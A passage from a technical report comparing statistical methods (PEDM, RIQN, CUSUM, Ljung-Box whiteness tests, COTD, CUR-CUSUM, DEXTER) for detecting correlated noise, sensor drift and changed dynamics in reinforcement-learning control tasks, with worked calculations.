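This formula doesn't include neighbouring noise values, and the variance is the same for white, 1-step and 2-step noise, so PEDM should perform at chance on all of them. On Reacher, its AUROCs are close to chance, ranging from 0.50 to 0.55.

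It does somewhat better on Cartpole, scoring 0.56 to 0.66, possibly because noise accumulates in the state. White-noise values largely cancel out, whereas correlated values tend to push in the same direction. With φ = 0.95, the sum of ten values has a standard deviation about 2.9 times as large as with white noise in the 1-step version, and about 2.1 times as large in the 2-step version (calculated for this report). The agent corrects some of this, but the cart and pole could still end up in positions that were rare in the training data, where the model predicts badly.

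If so, PEDM detects an unusual state caused by the noise, not the correlation itself. Consistent with this, PEDM's AUROC on Cartpole falls as the noise gets stronger, from 0.66 to 0.59 with 1-step noise and from 0.64 to 0.56 with 2-step noise. Strong white noise already drives the cart and pole far from balance during normal operation, so the model has more training data from such positions.

### The alarms on Reacher

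The detection times on ARNO Reacher contradict the sketch. PEDM+C, the version with CUSUM, raised an alarm after an average of 21.3 steps with light 1-step noise, 19.3 with medium and 18.1 with strong. With 2-step noise, the averages were between 193.6 and 200.8 steps, so it almost never raised an alarm.

On Reacher, PEDM+C detected 1-step noise about ten times faster than 2-step noise. If 1-step noise had reduced the errors, PEDM+C should not have raised an alarm, because the CUSUM total stays at or near zero when the scores fall below their normal mean.

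A badly chosen threshold can't explain this on its own. A threshold that was too low would have caused early alarms with 2-step noise as well, because the episodes are the same up to the switch.

The prediction errors probably did not rise at the switch. They would have risen if the noise had become much larger, but that should also have made 2-step noise easy to detect, and PEDM scored only 0.50 to 0.51 on it. If the shocks had kept their size, the error variance under 1-step noise with J = 1 and φ = 0.95 would have fallen from 2 to about 1.03 times the variance of the shocks (calculated here).

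The errors could also have risen because the arm went off course. Correlated noise misleads the agent in the same direction for many steps, so the arm might reach positions that the model predicts badly. But 2-step noise should have much the same effect, since the sum of ten values spreads about three quarters as widely as with 1-step noise. Going off course therefore doesn't easily explain why the AUROC was 0.87 with 1-step noise and 0.50 with 2-step noise.

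CUSUM can also raise an alarm when the average score does not rise, if high scores come in clusters. This may be why PEDM+C needed only 79.7 steps on Acrobot with medium 1-step noise, where PEDM's AUROC was 0.52. The explanation fits Reacher poorly, because with J = 1 and φ = 0.95 neighbouring errors have a correlation of only −0.025 (calculated here), so the sketch predicts no clusters.

The program may instead have treated drops in error as evidence of an anomaly, as the two-sided AUROC does. If it reversed the sign of the scores before adding them up, smaller errors would trigger an alarm quickly. The printed algorithm has no such step, but other odd Reacher results in the same paper would fit this explanation. When Nasvytis and colleagues applied a severe outside force to the arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, yet PEDM+C took 200.8 steps on average to detect the force. A severe offset to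 the actions also gave an AUROC of 0.98, and PEDM+C took 192.3 steps. On Cartpole, PEDM+C detected all the severe changes of this kind in one to three steps.

Severe changes almost certainly increase the errors on Reacher, since Haider and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.90 for them without flipping low values. PEDM+C therefore rarely raised an alarm in cases where the errors probably rose, but raised one quickly in the case where, according to the sketch, they fell. A reversed sign in the Reacher runs would explain both results. This is only a possibility, because it would not explain why PEDM+C detected severe action noise on Reacher in 52.7 steps on average.

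The results of 0.81 to 0.87 on Reacher show that PEDM's scores changed after the switch, but not whether the errors rose or fell, so they don't establish that an alarm for large errors would work. Nasvytis and colleagues have published their code, so someone could find out by comparing PEDM's average score before and after the switch.

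## Slow sensor drift and longer prediction horizons

Correlated noise fluctuates, so the error it adds to a reading eventually changes sign. When a sensor gradually loses its calibration, the error keeps growing in one direction. Danesh and Fern included sensor drift in their 2021 benchmark, three years before the ARTS and ARNO tests. The benchmark covers seven environments and eight anomaly types, with 10,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous runs each. Their detector retains information from earlier readings, can predict up to 20 steps ahead and adds up its scores over time, all of which could help it detect a slow fault.

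### How RIQN predicts and scores

The detector is a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the non-recurrent version to estimate the whole distribution of the reward an agent might collect, not just its average. A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of outcomes falls. The network takes the fraction as input and outputs the matching quantile, so feeding it random fractions between 0 and 1 produces random draws from the distribution.

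RIQN uses the same method to sample possible future values for each number in the observation. Its memory is a recurrent layer with 64 cells.

To look further ahead, RIQN feeds its own predictions back in as if they were observations, so small errors can compound. Chobanov's master's thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explains that Danesh and Fern counter this with scheduled sampling, a training method that gives the network some of its own predictions in place of real readings.

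The number of draws can also grow too large. If each of eight draws led to eight more at every step, a ten-step prediction would need over a billion. RIQN avoids this by replacing each new group of draws with its mean from the second step on, which keeps the total at eight. Danesh and Fern found that four draws gave worse results and that more than eight brought no gain.

Five separately trained networks make these predictions. If each network makes eight draws, there are 40 predictions for each number in the observation. The anomaly score is the average absolute distance between the real observation and all the predictions, whereas PEDM uses only the closest prediction. RIQN then runs CUSUM on its anomaly scores.

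Not all detectors before 2024 judged each step alone. RIQN combined prediction error with a running total three years before Nasvytis and colleagues added CUSUM to PEDM. RIQN is weak against slow drift because of the quantity it adds up.

### What the tests found

Danesh and Fern also tested a version of RIQN without memory. The AUROCs below are averages over the anomaly types. The third row comes from a flight simulator in which an autopilot holds an F-16 at a fixed airspeed.

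| Task | 1 step, memory | 1 step, no memory | 10 steps, memory | 10 steps, no memory | 20 steps, memory | 20 steps, no memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| F-16 airspeed | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Removing the memory lowers the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.15. Danesh and Fern say that memory matters most at long horizons, but only the results for Ant, a four-legged walker, support this. On the other two tasks, the drop changes little with the horizon.

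The horizon has very little effect on these averages. Across the seven standard control tasks, the mean AUROC (calculated for this report) is 0.925 for one-step predictions and 0.926 for ten-step predictions. With the longer horizon, detection got slightly worse on four tasks and slightly better on three. Drift is only one of the eight anomaly types, though, so a longer horizon could have improved detection of drift while worsening detection of faults that a one-step prediction already catches.

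Longer horizons delayed the alarms. On Acrobot, the average delay was 2.5 steps with one-step predictions, 11.4 with ten-step predictions and 22.0 with 20-step predictions. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the delays were 2.0, 11.0 and 20.9 steps. In both cases, the delay grew by about as many steps as the horizon did.

It is odd that the detection delay grows with the horizon, because a detector can compare each new reading with a forecast it made ten steps earlier, so a sudden jump in the sensor would produce a large error at once. The delay on Acrobot also rose from 6.4 to 17.1 and then 28.1 steps when Danesh and Fern based the alarm on the original features, which need no forecast. Their way of measuring delay probably includes the horizon, for example by starting each forecast only after the fault begins.

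The high AUROCs warrant caution because Haider and colleagues failed to reproduce them and because, as Chobanov points out, earlier work on this problem used deterministic environments without noise. Even a very slow drift can stand out when normal errors are tiny, but the same drift could be far harder to detect in a noisy sensor.

### Why drift escapes one-step prediction

Suppose a sensor's bias grows by b at every step, so that after k steps the reading is wrong by kb. The model starts its prediction from the previous reading, which was already wrong by (k − 1)b. If J is again the fraction of the last reading that the model passes into its prediction, the drift adds this much to the prediction error:

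kb − J(k − 1)b

With J = 1, this is b however large k becomes, as in the earlier example of the cart's position sensor. If that sensor kept drifting by 0.02 m per step, it would be off by a metre after 50 steps, but the prediction error would not have grown.

With J = 0.9, the error after 50 steps would be about 0.12 m (calculated for this report). Drift is therefore easier to detect in a quantity that tends to return to a fixed value, because the model predicts that return and the drifting reading does not show it.

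Checking whether the reading is plausible may not help either, because an agent that tries to keep the cart in the centre will steer by the faulty sensor. The reading then stays near the centre while the cart itself moves away from the centre.

Memory can help here, unlike in ARTS, where past readings have no value for predicting normal data. Take a quantity that changes slowly and has a noisy sensor. A good model with memory keeps a running estimate of the quantity and corrects it by a fraction α of each new prediction error. When the sensor drifts, the estimate falls behind until the correction at each step equals b, so the error settles at

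b / α

With α = 0.2, the steady error is 5b instead of b. Averaging over past readings also removes some of the sensor noise from the prediction. I calculate that the drift is about 6.4 times as large, relative to the random part of the error, as it would be for a model that receives only the last reading. This mechanism needs noisy sensors, so it probably does not explain why memory helped RIQN in noise-free tasks. Danesh and Fern attribute that gain to more accurate predictions.

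### Forecast recovery

Engineers in industrial quality control faced the same problem decades ago. They used control charts, which plot measurements from a production process and signal when one falls outside set limits. Traditional charts assume that measurements are independent, but in many processes each value depends on the previous one. Wardell's *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes* describes a solution that Alwan and Roberts proposed in 1988, which is to fit a time-series model to the process and plot the model's residuals (its signed prediction errors).

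The drawback is forecast recovery, in which the forecast adapts to the shifted readings after a lasting shift and the errors shrink again. Suppose the normal signal follows the AR rule with φ = 0.9 and its random shocks have a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast is 0.9 times the last reading. If the sensor suddenly reads 3 too high and stays there, the first error contains the whole shift of 3. From the next step on, the forecast includes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 of the shift, so only 0.3 remains in the error.

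A chart with limits at three standard deviations has roughly a 50% chance of catching the first error. If it misses, each later error has about a 0.4% chance of crossing a limit, so the alarm takes another 250 steps on average. With no fault, the chart raises a false alarm about every 370 steps (calculated here).

Plotting the raw readings can work better. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* (1992) compared Alwan and Roberts' charts with traditional ones, including a chart based on an exponentially weighted moving average, a running average that gives recent readings more weight. The moving-average chart's ability to detect shifts in the mean was quite robust to correlation in the data. A running average keeps the shift, whereas a one-step forecast error loses most of it after one step.

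The pattern also depends on where the fault enters. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* considers disturbances that are subject to the same inertia as the process itself. For an agent, these are semantic anomalies, such as a constant push on the cart. The table, calculated for this report, leaves out the random shocks and compares the sensor fault with a push that adds 0.3 to the state at every step.

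| Step | Sensor fault: shift in reading | Sensor fault: prediction error | Push: shift in state | Push: prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.30 |

The push also eventually shifts the state by 3, but it never causes a large error. After the first step, the prediction errors alone cannot distinguish the two faults. A detector can still catch a gradual change in the dynamics if the change becomes large enough. PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.869, on such a fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026).

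### The cost of discarding the sign

A steady error of 0.3 is small compared with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, but it is always in the same direction. How quickly a detector can find it depends on whether the detector uses the direction of errors as well as their size.

Let δ be the steady error that the fault adds, and e the prediction error at one step. With independent Gaussian errors, the evidence that e provides for the fault, in nats, is

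- with the sign: δe − δ²/2
- from the size alone: ln cosh(δe) − δ²/2

In the second formula, cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which has the same value for e and −e. It appears because a detector that uses only the size of e has to allow for both signs.

If the fault is real and δ = 0.3, the signed error gives an average of 0.045 nats of evidence per step, and its size alone gives about 0.0019. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 requires 4.6 nats, so a detector that keeps the sign needs roughly 100 steps, and one that discards it needs about 2,400 (calculated here).

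The difference is so large because a positive shift makes positive errors bigger and negative errors smaller. When the detector takes absolute values, these changes nearly cancel, and the average absolute error rises only from 0.798 to 0.834. For small δ, the evidence per step is δ²/2 if the detector keeps the sign of the error and about δ⁴/4 if it discards the sign. If the drift is half as fast, a signed test therefore needs four times as many steps, and an unsigned test needs 16 times as many.

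This limits how much CUSUM can help RIQN and PEDM+C, because both add up scores that have already lost the sign of the error. Danesh and Fern also subtract a small allowance at every step, which makes slow drift even harder to detect. In this example, where the score is the absolute error, an allowance above 0.036 would cancel the entire rise in the average score, and the total would have no upward trend however long the drift lasted.

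The remedy is to run CUSUM on each sensor's signed errors, with separate totals for upward and downward drift. The 17 numbers in the Reacher state would need 34 totals, so the thresholds would have to be higher to keep false alarms rare. Even with higher thresholds, there is plenty of room to improve on the 2,400 steps.

A bigger obstacle is that learned models have consistent errors of their own. If a model always predicts slightly too low a speed when the arm is stretched out, keeping the arm stretched out will produce a run of positive errors that looks like drift. Subtracting the average signed error on normal data removes a constant bias, but not one that changes with the agent's position. A detector that keeps the sign of the error therefore needs a model whose errors average to zero over the situations the agent encounters.

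### What a longer horizon buys

A longer horizon can recover some of the lost information without a change to the score. Consider a random walk, a signal in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent shock. The best forecast for D steps ahead is simply the current reading. If the sensor drifts by b per step, the error D steps later consists of a drift part and a random part:

- drift part: Db
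- standard deviation of the random part: √D times that of one shock

The ratio of drift to random error therefore grows as √D. For a drift of 0.3 shock standard deviations per step, the figures are as follows (worked out here):

| Horizon D | Drift part | Random part | Ratio | Steps to odds of 100 to 1 without the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 340 |
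| 20 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.34 | 220 |

The values in the last column hold if the detector uses only one forecast error in every D steps, so that no two errors share any shocks.

In a random walk, the ten-step error is the sum of the ten signed one-step errors. The detector takes the absolute value only after this sum, so positive and negative shocks partly cancel while the drift adds up. A signed test on one-step errors still does better, at about 100 steps, because it never discards the sign.

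A longer horizon delays detection, because the drift needs D steps to contribute its full amount and a detector that relies on this accumulation has to wait at least that long. If the agent is likely to crash within ten steps, a 20-step horizon is of little use for detecting the drift in time.

A longer horizon also delays the point at which the forecast adjusts to the shifted readings. In the earlier example with φ = 0.9 and a sensor shift of 3, a ten-step forecast would leave the full shift in the error for ten steps and about 1.95 after that, compared with 0.3 after the first step for a one-step forecast. But the random part of the ten-step error has a standard deviation of 2.15 instead of 1 (worked out here). The one-step forecast is therefore better at catching the initial jump and the ten-step forecast is better at detecting that the shift has persisted, so running both would cover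 both cases.

These calculations assume an ideal model, but a learned model's errors build up over a long forecast. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) reports a similar problem in a detector for general time series that predicts part of a neural network's internal activity instead of the next sensor reading. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that rewards finding anomalies with few false alarms, was highest at 0.545 for one-step predictions and was 0.056 lower at a horizon of 25. The paper attributes the drop to greater variance in the scores. A longer horizon therefore helps detect slow drift only if the accumulated drift outweighs this extra variance, and a test that mixes many kinds of anomaly won't show whether it does.

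According to the Assured Autonomy project page, Danesh and Fern's model can also predict a feature's accumulated total over a future horizon instead of its value at the end. This might suit slow faults better because, as in a long forecast, random errors cancel while errors in the same direction add up.

This could help even with the pure noise of ARTS, where forecasting a single value fails at any horizon. The sum of ten readings varies more when the readings are correlated, as does the noise that builds up in the state on ARNS. With φ = 0.95, a detector that scored the size of the error in that sum would reach an AUROC of about 0.79 for 1-step correlation and 0.72 for 2-step correlation, whereas PEDM stayed at chance. The first two figures are this report's own calculations and apply once all ten readings come from the correlated noise.

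## Testing prediction errors for correlation

A detector can keep its dynamics model and still respond to correlated deviations if it tests whether successive prediction errors are correlated, instead of judging each one by its size. Control engineers have known this approach for about half a century. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) lists statistical tests on "innovations", the engineers' term for signed prediction errors, among the ways to detect sudden failures.

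### Why a correct model leaves white errors

Much of this work uses the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of a system's state. At each step it predicts the next reading, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the signed prediction error. The model with memory in the drift example worked the same way.

If the filter's model is correct, its prediction errors are white noise. Its predictions are already the best possible, and correlation between the errors would make better ones possible. For example, if each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, adding half of the last error to the next prediction would cut the variance of the errors by a quarter.

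Doraiswami and Cheded (2017) state in *Fault Detection and Isolation* that the filter's errors are white noise with a mean of zero if and only if its model matches the system. If the two differ, the errors contain an extra term that indicates the fault. The result is for linear systems with white disturbances and white sensor noise, so it applies only approximately to a walking robot.

Correlated errors are therefore evidence of a fault even when every error is small. According to *Aircraft sensor fault diagnosis based on Kalman filter innovation sequence*, Willsky (1976) and Himmelblau (1978) discussed ways to test whether the errors are white. Such a test suits the pure noise of ARTS, because the ideal model's errors are white before the switch and correlated after it.

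### Three tests on the same errors

The per-step chi-square test divides the squared prediction error by the error's variance during normal operation. For Gaussian errors from one sensor, the result exceeds 3.84 in 5% of normal steps. The test checks the size of each error without taking into account the order in which the errors occur.

The lag-1 product is each signed error times the previous one. It is positive when the two errors have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. If the errors are white noise, the products average zero. The test adds up the products over a window of errors and divides by the standard deviation this sum would have on white noise.

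The Ljung-Box test, which the statisticians Greta Ljung and George Box published in 1978, covers several lags at once. It uses the statistic

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of errors in the window, rₖ is their autocorrelation at lag k, and the sum runs from lag 1 to lag m. If the errors are white noise, rₖ has a variance of about (n − k) / (n(n + 2)), so each term is roughly the square of a standard normal variable. Q then follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. The 5% limit is 3.84 for one lag, 5.99 for two and 18.3 for ten.

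The eight made-up numbers from the introduction to autocorrelation can serve as prediction errors with a normal standard deviation of 0.80. These are the results for both orders (calculated here):

| Test | White order | Correlated order | 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-step chi-square, largest value | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.84 |
| Lag-1 product, standardized sum | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.64 |
| Ljung-Box, one lag | 0.01 | 6.0 | 3.84 |

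The chi-square test gives the same result for both orders, while the other two tests give different results. The limits for those two tests are only approximate with so few errors.

A longer window gives a clearer result. With n = 30 and r₁ = 0.8,

Q = 30 × 32 × 0.64 / 29 ≈ 21

White noise would produce a value this high about four times in a million.

A test that covers only lag 1 will miss 2-step noise, but adding lags raises the limit that Q must exceed. If 30 errors have r₂ = 0.5 and no correlation at any other lag, Q is 8.6, which exceeds the limit for two lags but not for ten.

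Ljung-Box can also miss sensor drift, because its usual form subtracts the window's own mean from the errors and so removes any steady offset. Subtracting the mean measured during normal operation would preserve the offset, but a steady error of 0.3 standard deviations would then produce an r₁ of only about 0.08, and the test would need more than 500 errors to detect it (calculated here). Adding up the signed errors works much better for a steady offset and took about 100 steps in the earlier example.

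### Why a window of ten is weak

A long window delays the alarm, but a short one can miss weaker correlation. With ten errors and one lag, Q is 13.3 times r₁², so r₁ has to exceed 0.54 for Q to reach the 5% limit.

Even strongly correlated errors often fall short of that threshold. Over ten steps, slow noise mostly stays at one level, and the test removes this level when it subtracts the window's mean. Ten errors that rise in a straight line have an r₁ of only 0.70. For AR noise with φ = 0.95, r₁ is typically about 0.53 in a window of ten, which puts Q at the limit, so the test would miss the correlation about half the time. In a window of 30, r₁ is typically about 0.81, close to the value in the example above. These figures were all calculated for this report, using a ratio of averages for the AR noise.

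The 5% limit also produces far too many false alarms for continuous monitoring. A 200-step episode contains 20 separate windows of ten steps, and the chance of at least one false alarm among them is 64%. Keeping false alarms to 1% of episodes would require a chi-square limit of 12.1. No window of ten can reach it, because the highest possible r₁ after subtracting the mean is 0.84, which gives a Q of 9.4. An operator could set a lower limit by simulating white noise, but only a correlation close to the maximum would exceed it. For windows of 30, the corresponding limit is 9.9, well below the typical Q of 21.

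Combining several sensors can make up for a short window. If the prediction errors of four sensors with independent noise all become time-correlated at once, their Q values add up to about 15 in a window of ten, above the 5% limit of 9.5 for the total.

### Likelihood ratios when the correlation is unknown

Ten errors contain plenty of evidence. For φ = 0.95, each pair of neighbours provides 1.16 nats, as derived earlier, so nine pairs provide about 10.5 nats, or odds of 35,000 to 1. Ljung-Box wastes most of this because it estimates the mean and variance from the window itself. A likelihood ratio uses their normal values, so if the errors lie much closer together than their normal spread would suggest, it can count that as evidence too.

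That calculation assumed a known φ, which an operator won't have. The following table, calculated here for noise of constant size, gives the average evidence per step in nats when the test assumes one value and the noise has another:

| Assumed φ | True φ = 0.5 | True φ = 0.8 | True φ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | −3.22 | −0.30 | 1.16 |

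The test can fail if the assumed correlation is too high, whereas assuming too little only slows it down. A high assumed correlation implies that neighbouring errors are nearly equal, so ordinary differences between them count as evidence for white noise.

One solution is to calculate the ratio for several candidate values of φ and use the largest. This generalized likelihood ratio test raises the false alarm rate, since each candidate can fit white noise by chance. With ten candidates, such as five values of φ at each of two lags, a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of episodes could give them in up to 10%.

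A neater alternative is to average the ten ratios. On white noise each ratio has an expected value of 1, so their average does too, and the original threshold remains valid. In the worst case, only one candidate fits. Because its ratio is divided by ten in the average, it must be ten times as large to reach the threshold, which takes 2.3 extra nats. With φ = 0.95 this delays the alarm by about two steps, from nine to eleven (calculated here). A candidate doesn't have to match the true φ exactly, since a candidate of 0.9 still gives 1.07 nats per step when the true value is 0.95.

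No passive test, including any refinement of these, can detect a deviation that leaves the distribution of the whole observation stream unchanged.

### Normal errors are often correlated too

The main difficulty with whiteness tests is that a learned model's errors are often correlated when nothing is wrong. The errors of a one-step model such as PEDM are correlated whenever the sensors are noisy, even if the model has learned the dynamics perfectly.

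On ARNO, the noise part of the error is nₜ₊₁ − Jnₜ, where J is the fraction of the last reading that the model passes into its prediction. Each noise value therefore enters two successive errors, first directly and then with the opposite sign. This creates a negative correlation between neighbouring errors even if the noise itself is white. The table gives the lag-1 autocorrelation of the noise part, calculated for this report with φ = 0.95:

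| J | White noise (normal) | 1-step noise | 2-step noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.79 | −0.78 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.03 | −0.98 |

With J = 1, the anomaly in the 1-step version makes the prediction errors almost white. An ordinary Ljung-Box test on 30 errors would give a Q of about 8.3 in normal operation and close to zero during the anomaly. The test would therefore raise false alarms on the normal stream and stop raising them when the anomaly began.

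The test therefore has to compare r₁ with its value in normal operation, not with zero. In a window of 30, the normal r₁ with J = 1 varies around −0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. One type of correlated noise raises it by 0.475 and the other lowers it by the same amount, which is 3.7 standard deviations. The 2-step result is more useful because 2-step noise leaves the size of the errors unchanged, and PEDM scored 0.50 to 0.51 on it in Reacher. A real model would give a somewhat less clear result because its own mistakes would dilute the effect.

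This doesn't contradict the theory of the Kalman filter. A model that receives only the last noisy reading can't make the best possible prediction, because it can't average out some of the noise as a filter with memory can. A whiteness test that uses zero correlation as its reference therefore needs a model that has memory and has learned to use it well.

Errors can also be correlated in size rather than sign. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) examined models that forecast the paths of vehicles and other road users. On three real traffic datasets, the errors formed a low group and a high group, with 5.9% to 42.3% of errors in the high group, depending on the model and dataset. On highways, the errors mostly stayed in the low group, with occasional runs of high errors when a vehicle merged or changed lanes.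 In cities, they switched between groups more often. Agent counts, speeds and map images did not reliably indicate a switch.

Such spells cause extra false alarms in a whiteness test even if the signs of the errors are random. Suppose the errors' standard deviation is 1 in four fifths of all steps and 3 in the rest, with long spells of each. A few spells of large errors then dominate r₁, so it varies about 1.6 times as widely as on ordinary white noise. A limit meant to give false alarms in 5% of windows would give them in about 22% of long windows (calculated here). Dividing each error by the standard deviation normal for the current situation would correct this, if the detector can identify the situation.

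Preprocessing can add correlation as well. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) monitored the total reward per episode while two agents learned to communicate, using a test that compares the distribution of recent values with that of earlier ones. The test raised no false alarms on the raw rewards before the reward rule changed, but it missed the change in two of three runs. When applied to moving averages over eight episodes, it raised about 298 false alarms per run. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight values, so they would have a correlation of 0.875 even if the rewards were independent. The standard version of the test assumes independent values, so this correlation probably explains many of the false alarms, but Saberi Khomami and Vassileva did not isolate the cause.

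Two simple methods account for the correlation present in normal runs. The first fits a small time-series model to the errors from those runs and tests the remainder for whiteness. A steady offset will mostly fade from the remainder through forecast recovery, so this method needs a separate test for offsets. The second computes r₁ or Q on held-out normal episodes and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of episodes exceeds it. This requires no assumption about the shape of the correlation, but it needs enough normal episodes to measure rare values.

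Neither method works well if the correlation depends on what the agent is doing. A robot arm's prediction errors may be nearly uncorrelated over time when it moves freely and strongly correlated when it is stretched out. A threshold that avoids false alarms in both cases will be too loose for free movement.

Improving the model would reduce the problem at its source. Before fitting their model, Doraiswami and Cheded deliberately vary the system by inserting adjustable filters at its inputs or outputs and changing the settings one at a time, then in pairs and larger combinations. A model fitted to all the data has much smaller errors under such variations than one fitted to a single operating condition. For a learning agent, the equivalent would be to train the dynamics model on a wide range of acceptable conditions. If that range includes changes that the operator wants to detect, the model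 may learn to predict those too.

### What recent detectors do with the errors

Three recent detectors combine learned or filter-based models with formal statistical tests, but all three use only the size of the errors.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* describes a detector called COTD. Its five networks each compress the next state into a short code and reconstruct it, with the current state as additional input. If the transition was common in training, the reconstruction should be accurate. Prashant and colleagues tested COTD in four control tasks with 2,000 episodes each, half normal and half with altered physics or random changes to the actions.

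 On the altered episodes its AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM.

COTD sets its threshold using conformal prediction, which ranks a new error among errors from normal operation. A chosen fraction δ of the normal errors fall below the threshold, and COTD raises an alarm if the errors of all five networks exceed it. The paper claims that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

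The threshold comes from normal data alone, so the guarantee can hold only if anomalies produce errors at least as large as normal ones. The guarantee also puts no limit on false alarms. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm as printed would raise an alarm on at least 75% of normal steps (calculated here). The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and its detector uses five networks partly to reduce false alarms. On ARTS, the distribution of errors doesn't change at the switch, so such a detector would raise alarms equally often before and after it.

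Conformal prediction also assumes that the normal and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent errors from one distribution satisfy this, but correlated errors generally don't. COTD collects its normal errors from consecutive steps, and the paper does not discuss how they depend on each other. According to the paper, predicting two steps ahead makes detection more accurate but later, much like the longer horizons in the drift example.

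Guo and Su designed their detector, Mode-Aware CUSUM, around the two groups of errors. At each step it does the following:

1. Assign the current error to the low or high group, whichever is more probable given that error.
2. Calculate how much more probable the error is under the anomaly than under normal operation in that group, and add the logarithm of this ratio to the group's running total.
3. Compare the total with a threshold that depends on the spread of the group's last 50 errors.

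With one of the forecasting models, this raised the AUROC from 0.87 for an ordinary CUSUM to 0.93. In simulations where the next group depended on the current one, the average delay fell from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. When the group never changed, it fell only from 12.3 to 11.8. These results assume the detector has the distribution of errors during the anomaly. In a separate comparison, the delay was 8.2 steps with this information and 12.4 without it.

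Mode-Aware CUSUM does not use the order of the errors when it assigns them to a group, although Guo and Su found that the groups persist. A fault that enlarges the errors could therefore move them into the high group, where they look more ordinary. The classical guarantees for CUSUM assume that errors before the change are independent and have a fixed, known distribution. Switching between groups violates these assumptions, and Guo and Su leave formal false-alarm guarantees for that case to a companion paper.

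Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, avoid assuming any particular distribution. They take the squared prediction error e, cap it at a value C to limit the effect of isolated spikes, and compute the score

(e − μ)² − σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the capped error on normal data. The score averages zero in normal operation and rises if the errors become larger on average or more variable. Their CUR-CUSUM adds up these scores, minus a small allowance at each step.

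They tested CUR-CUSUM on a simulated target that climbs in a steady spiral and starts to accelerate at step 50. With its threshold set for an average of at least 5,000 steps between false alarms, CUR-CUSUM detected every change after an average of 20.5 steps and raised no early alarms. A competing method that compares blocks of recent and earlier errors took 20.6 steps with its best block size but 44.5 with its smallest, and choosing the best size requires examples of the fault.

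Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos note that their tests cannot detect a change that makes the errors smaller on average, or less variable around the same average. If correlated noise reduces the errors on ARNO Reacher, as predicted in the sketch, CUR-CUSUM would not detect the noise. On ARTS, the average score would stay at its normal value of zero.

Their main proofs assume independent errors. An appendix uses a weaker condition that allows the errors to depend on each other as long as the expected score is zero whatever came before. The two groups that Guo and Su found would violate even this condition, because a large error makes another more likely and so raises the expected score.

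Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos suggest that well-trained models produce nearly independent errors, and cite their low false-alarm rates as evidence. But they point out that their thresholds are conservative, so the rates could be low even if the errors were correlated. A Ljung-Box test on the errors from normal runs, and another on the squared errors, would check this more directly.

Their method could be adapted to detect correlation, because the proof of its false-alarm guarantee works for any bounded score whose expected value is zero given the past. One such score is the product of each signed error and the one before it, capped on both sides, provided that each new error is equally likely to be positive or negative at any given size. The guarantee would then hold even if large errors tend to follow large ones and small errors tend to follow small ones.

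Such a guarantee makes detection much slower, though. With errors capped at two standard deviations and the same target of 5,000 steps between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of roughly 360 steps for noise with φ = 0.95 (calculated here). That is longer than a 200-step episode, whereas the likelihood ratio needed about nine steps by assuming Gaussian errors. An operator could get earlier alarms by using held-out normal episodes to set a lower threshold, but the false-alarm rate would then depend on how well those episodes represent normal operation.

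## Time-series features instead of prediction: DEXTER

A whiteness test or likelihood ratio responds only to the kinds of correlation its designer chose in advance. Nasvytis and colleagues wanted a detector for faults that nobody has specified. Their method, DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor and checks whether they are unusual compared with normal runs. It doesn't use a dynamics model or make predictions.

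### From readings to a score

Training needs only normal data and takes three steps:

1. Cut the recorded runs into windows of ten timesteps.
2. For each window, compute a list of statistics, or features, for each number in the observation. The features come from tsfresh, a Python library, and Aljaafari and colleagues put the length of the list at 794.
3. For each number in the observation, fit an isolation forest, which is a method for finding unusual points, to its feature lists.

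The cart-and-pole task therefore needs four forests. During operation, DEXTER computes the same features from the latest ten readings after each step. Each forest gives its sensor a score, and the average of the four scores is the anomaly score for that step. The calculation doesn't use the agent's actions.

Nasvytis and colleagues chose ten steps as a compromise. A longer window gives more meaningful features but delays the alarm.

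### Which features respond to correlation

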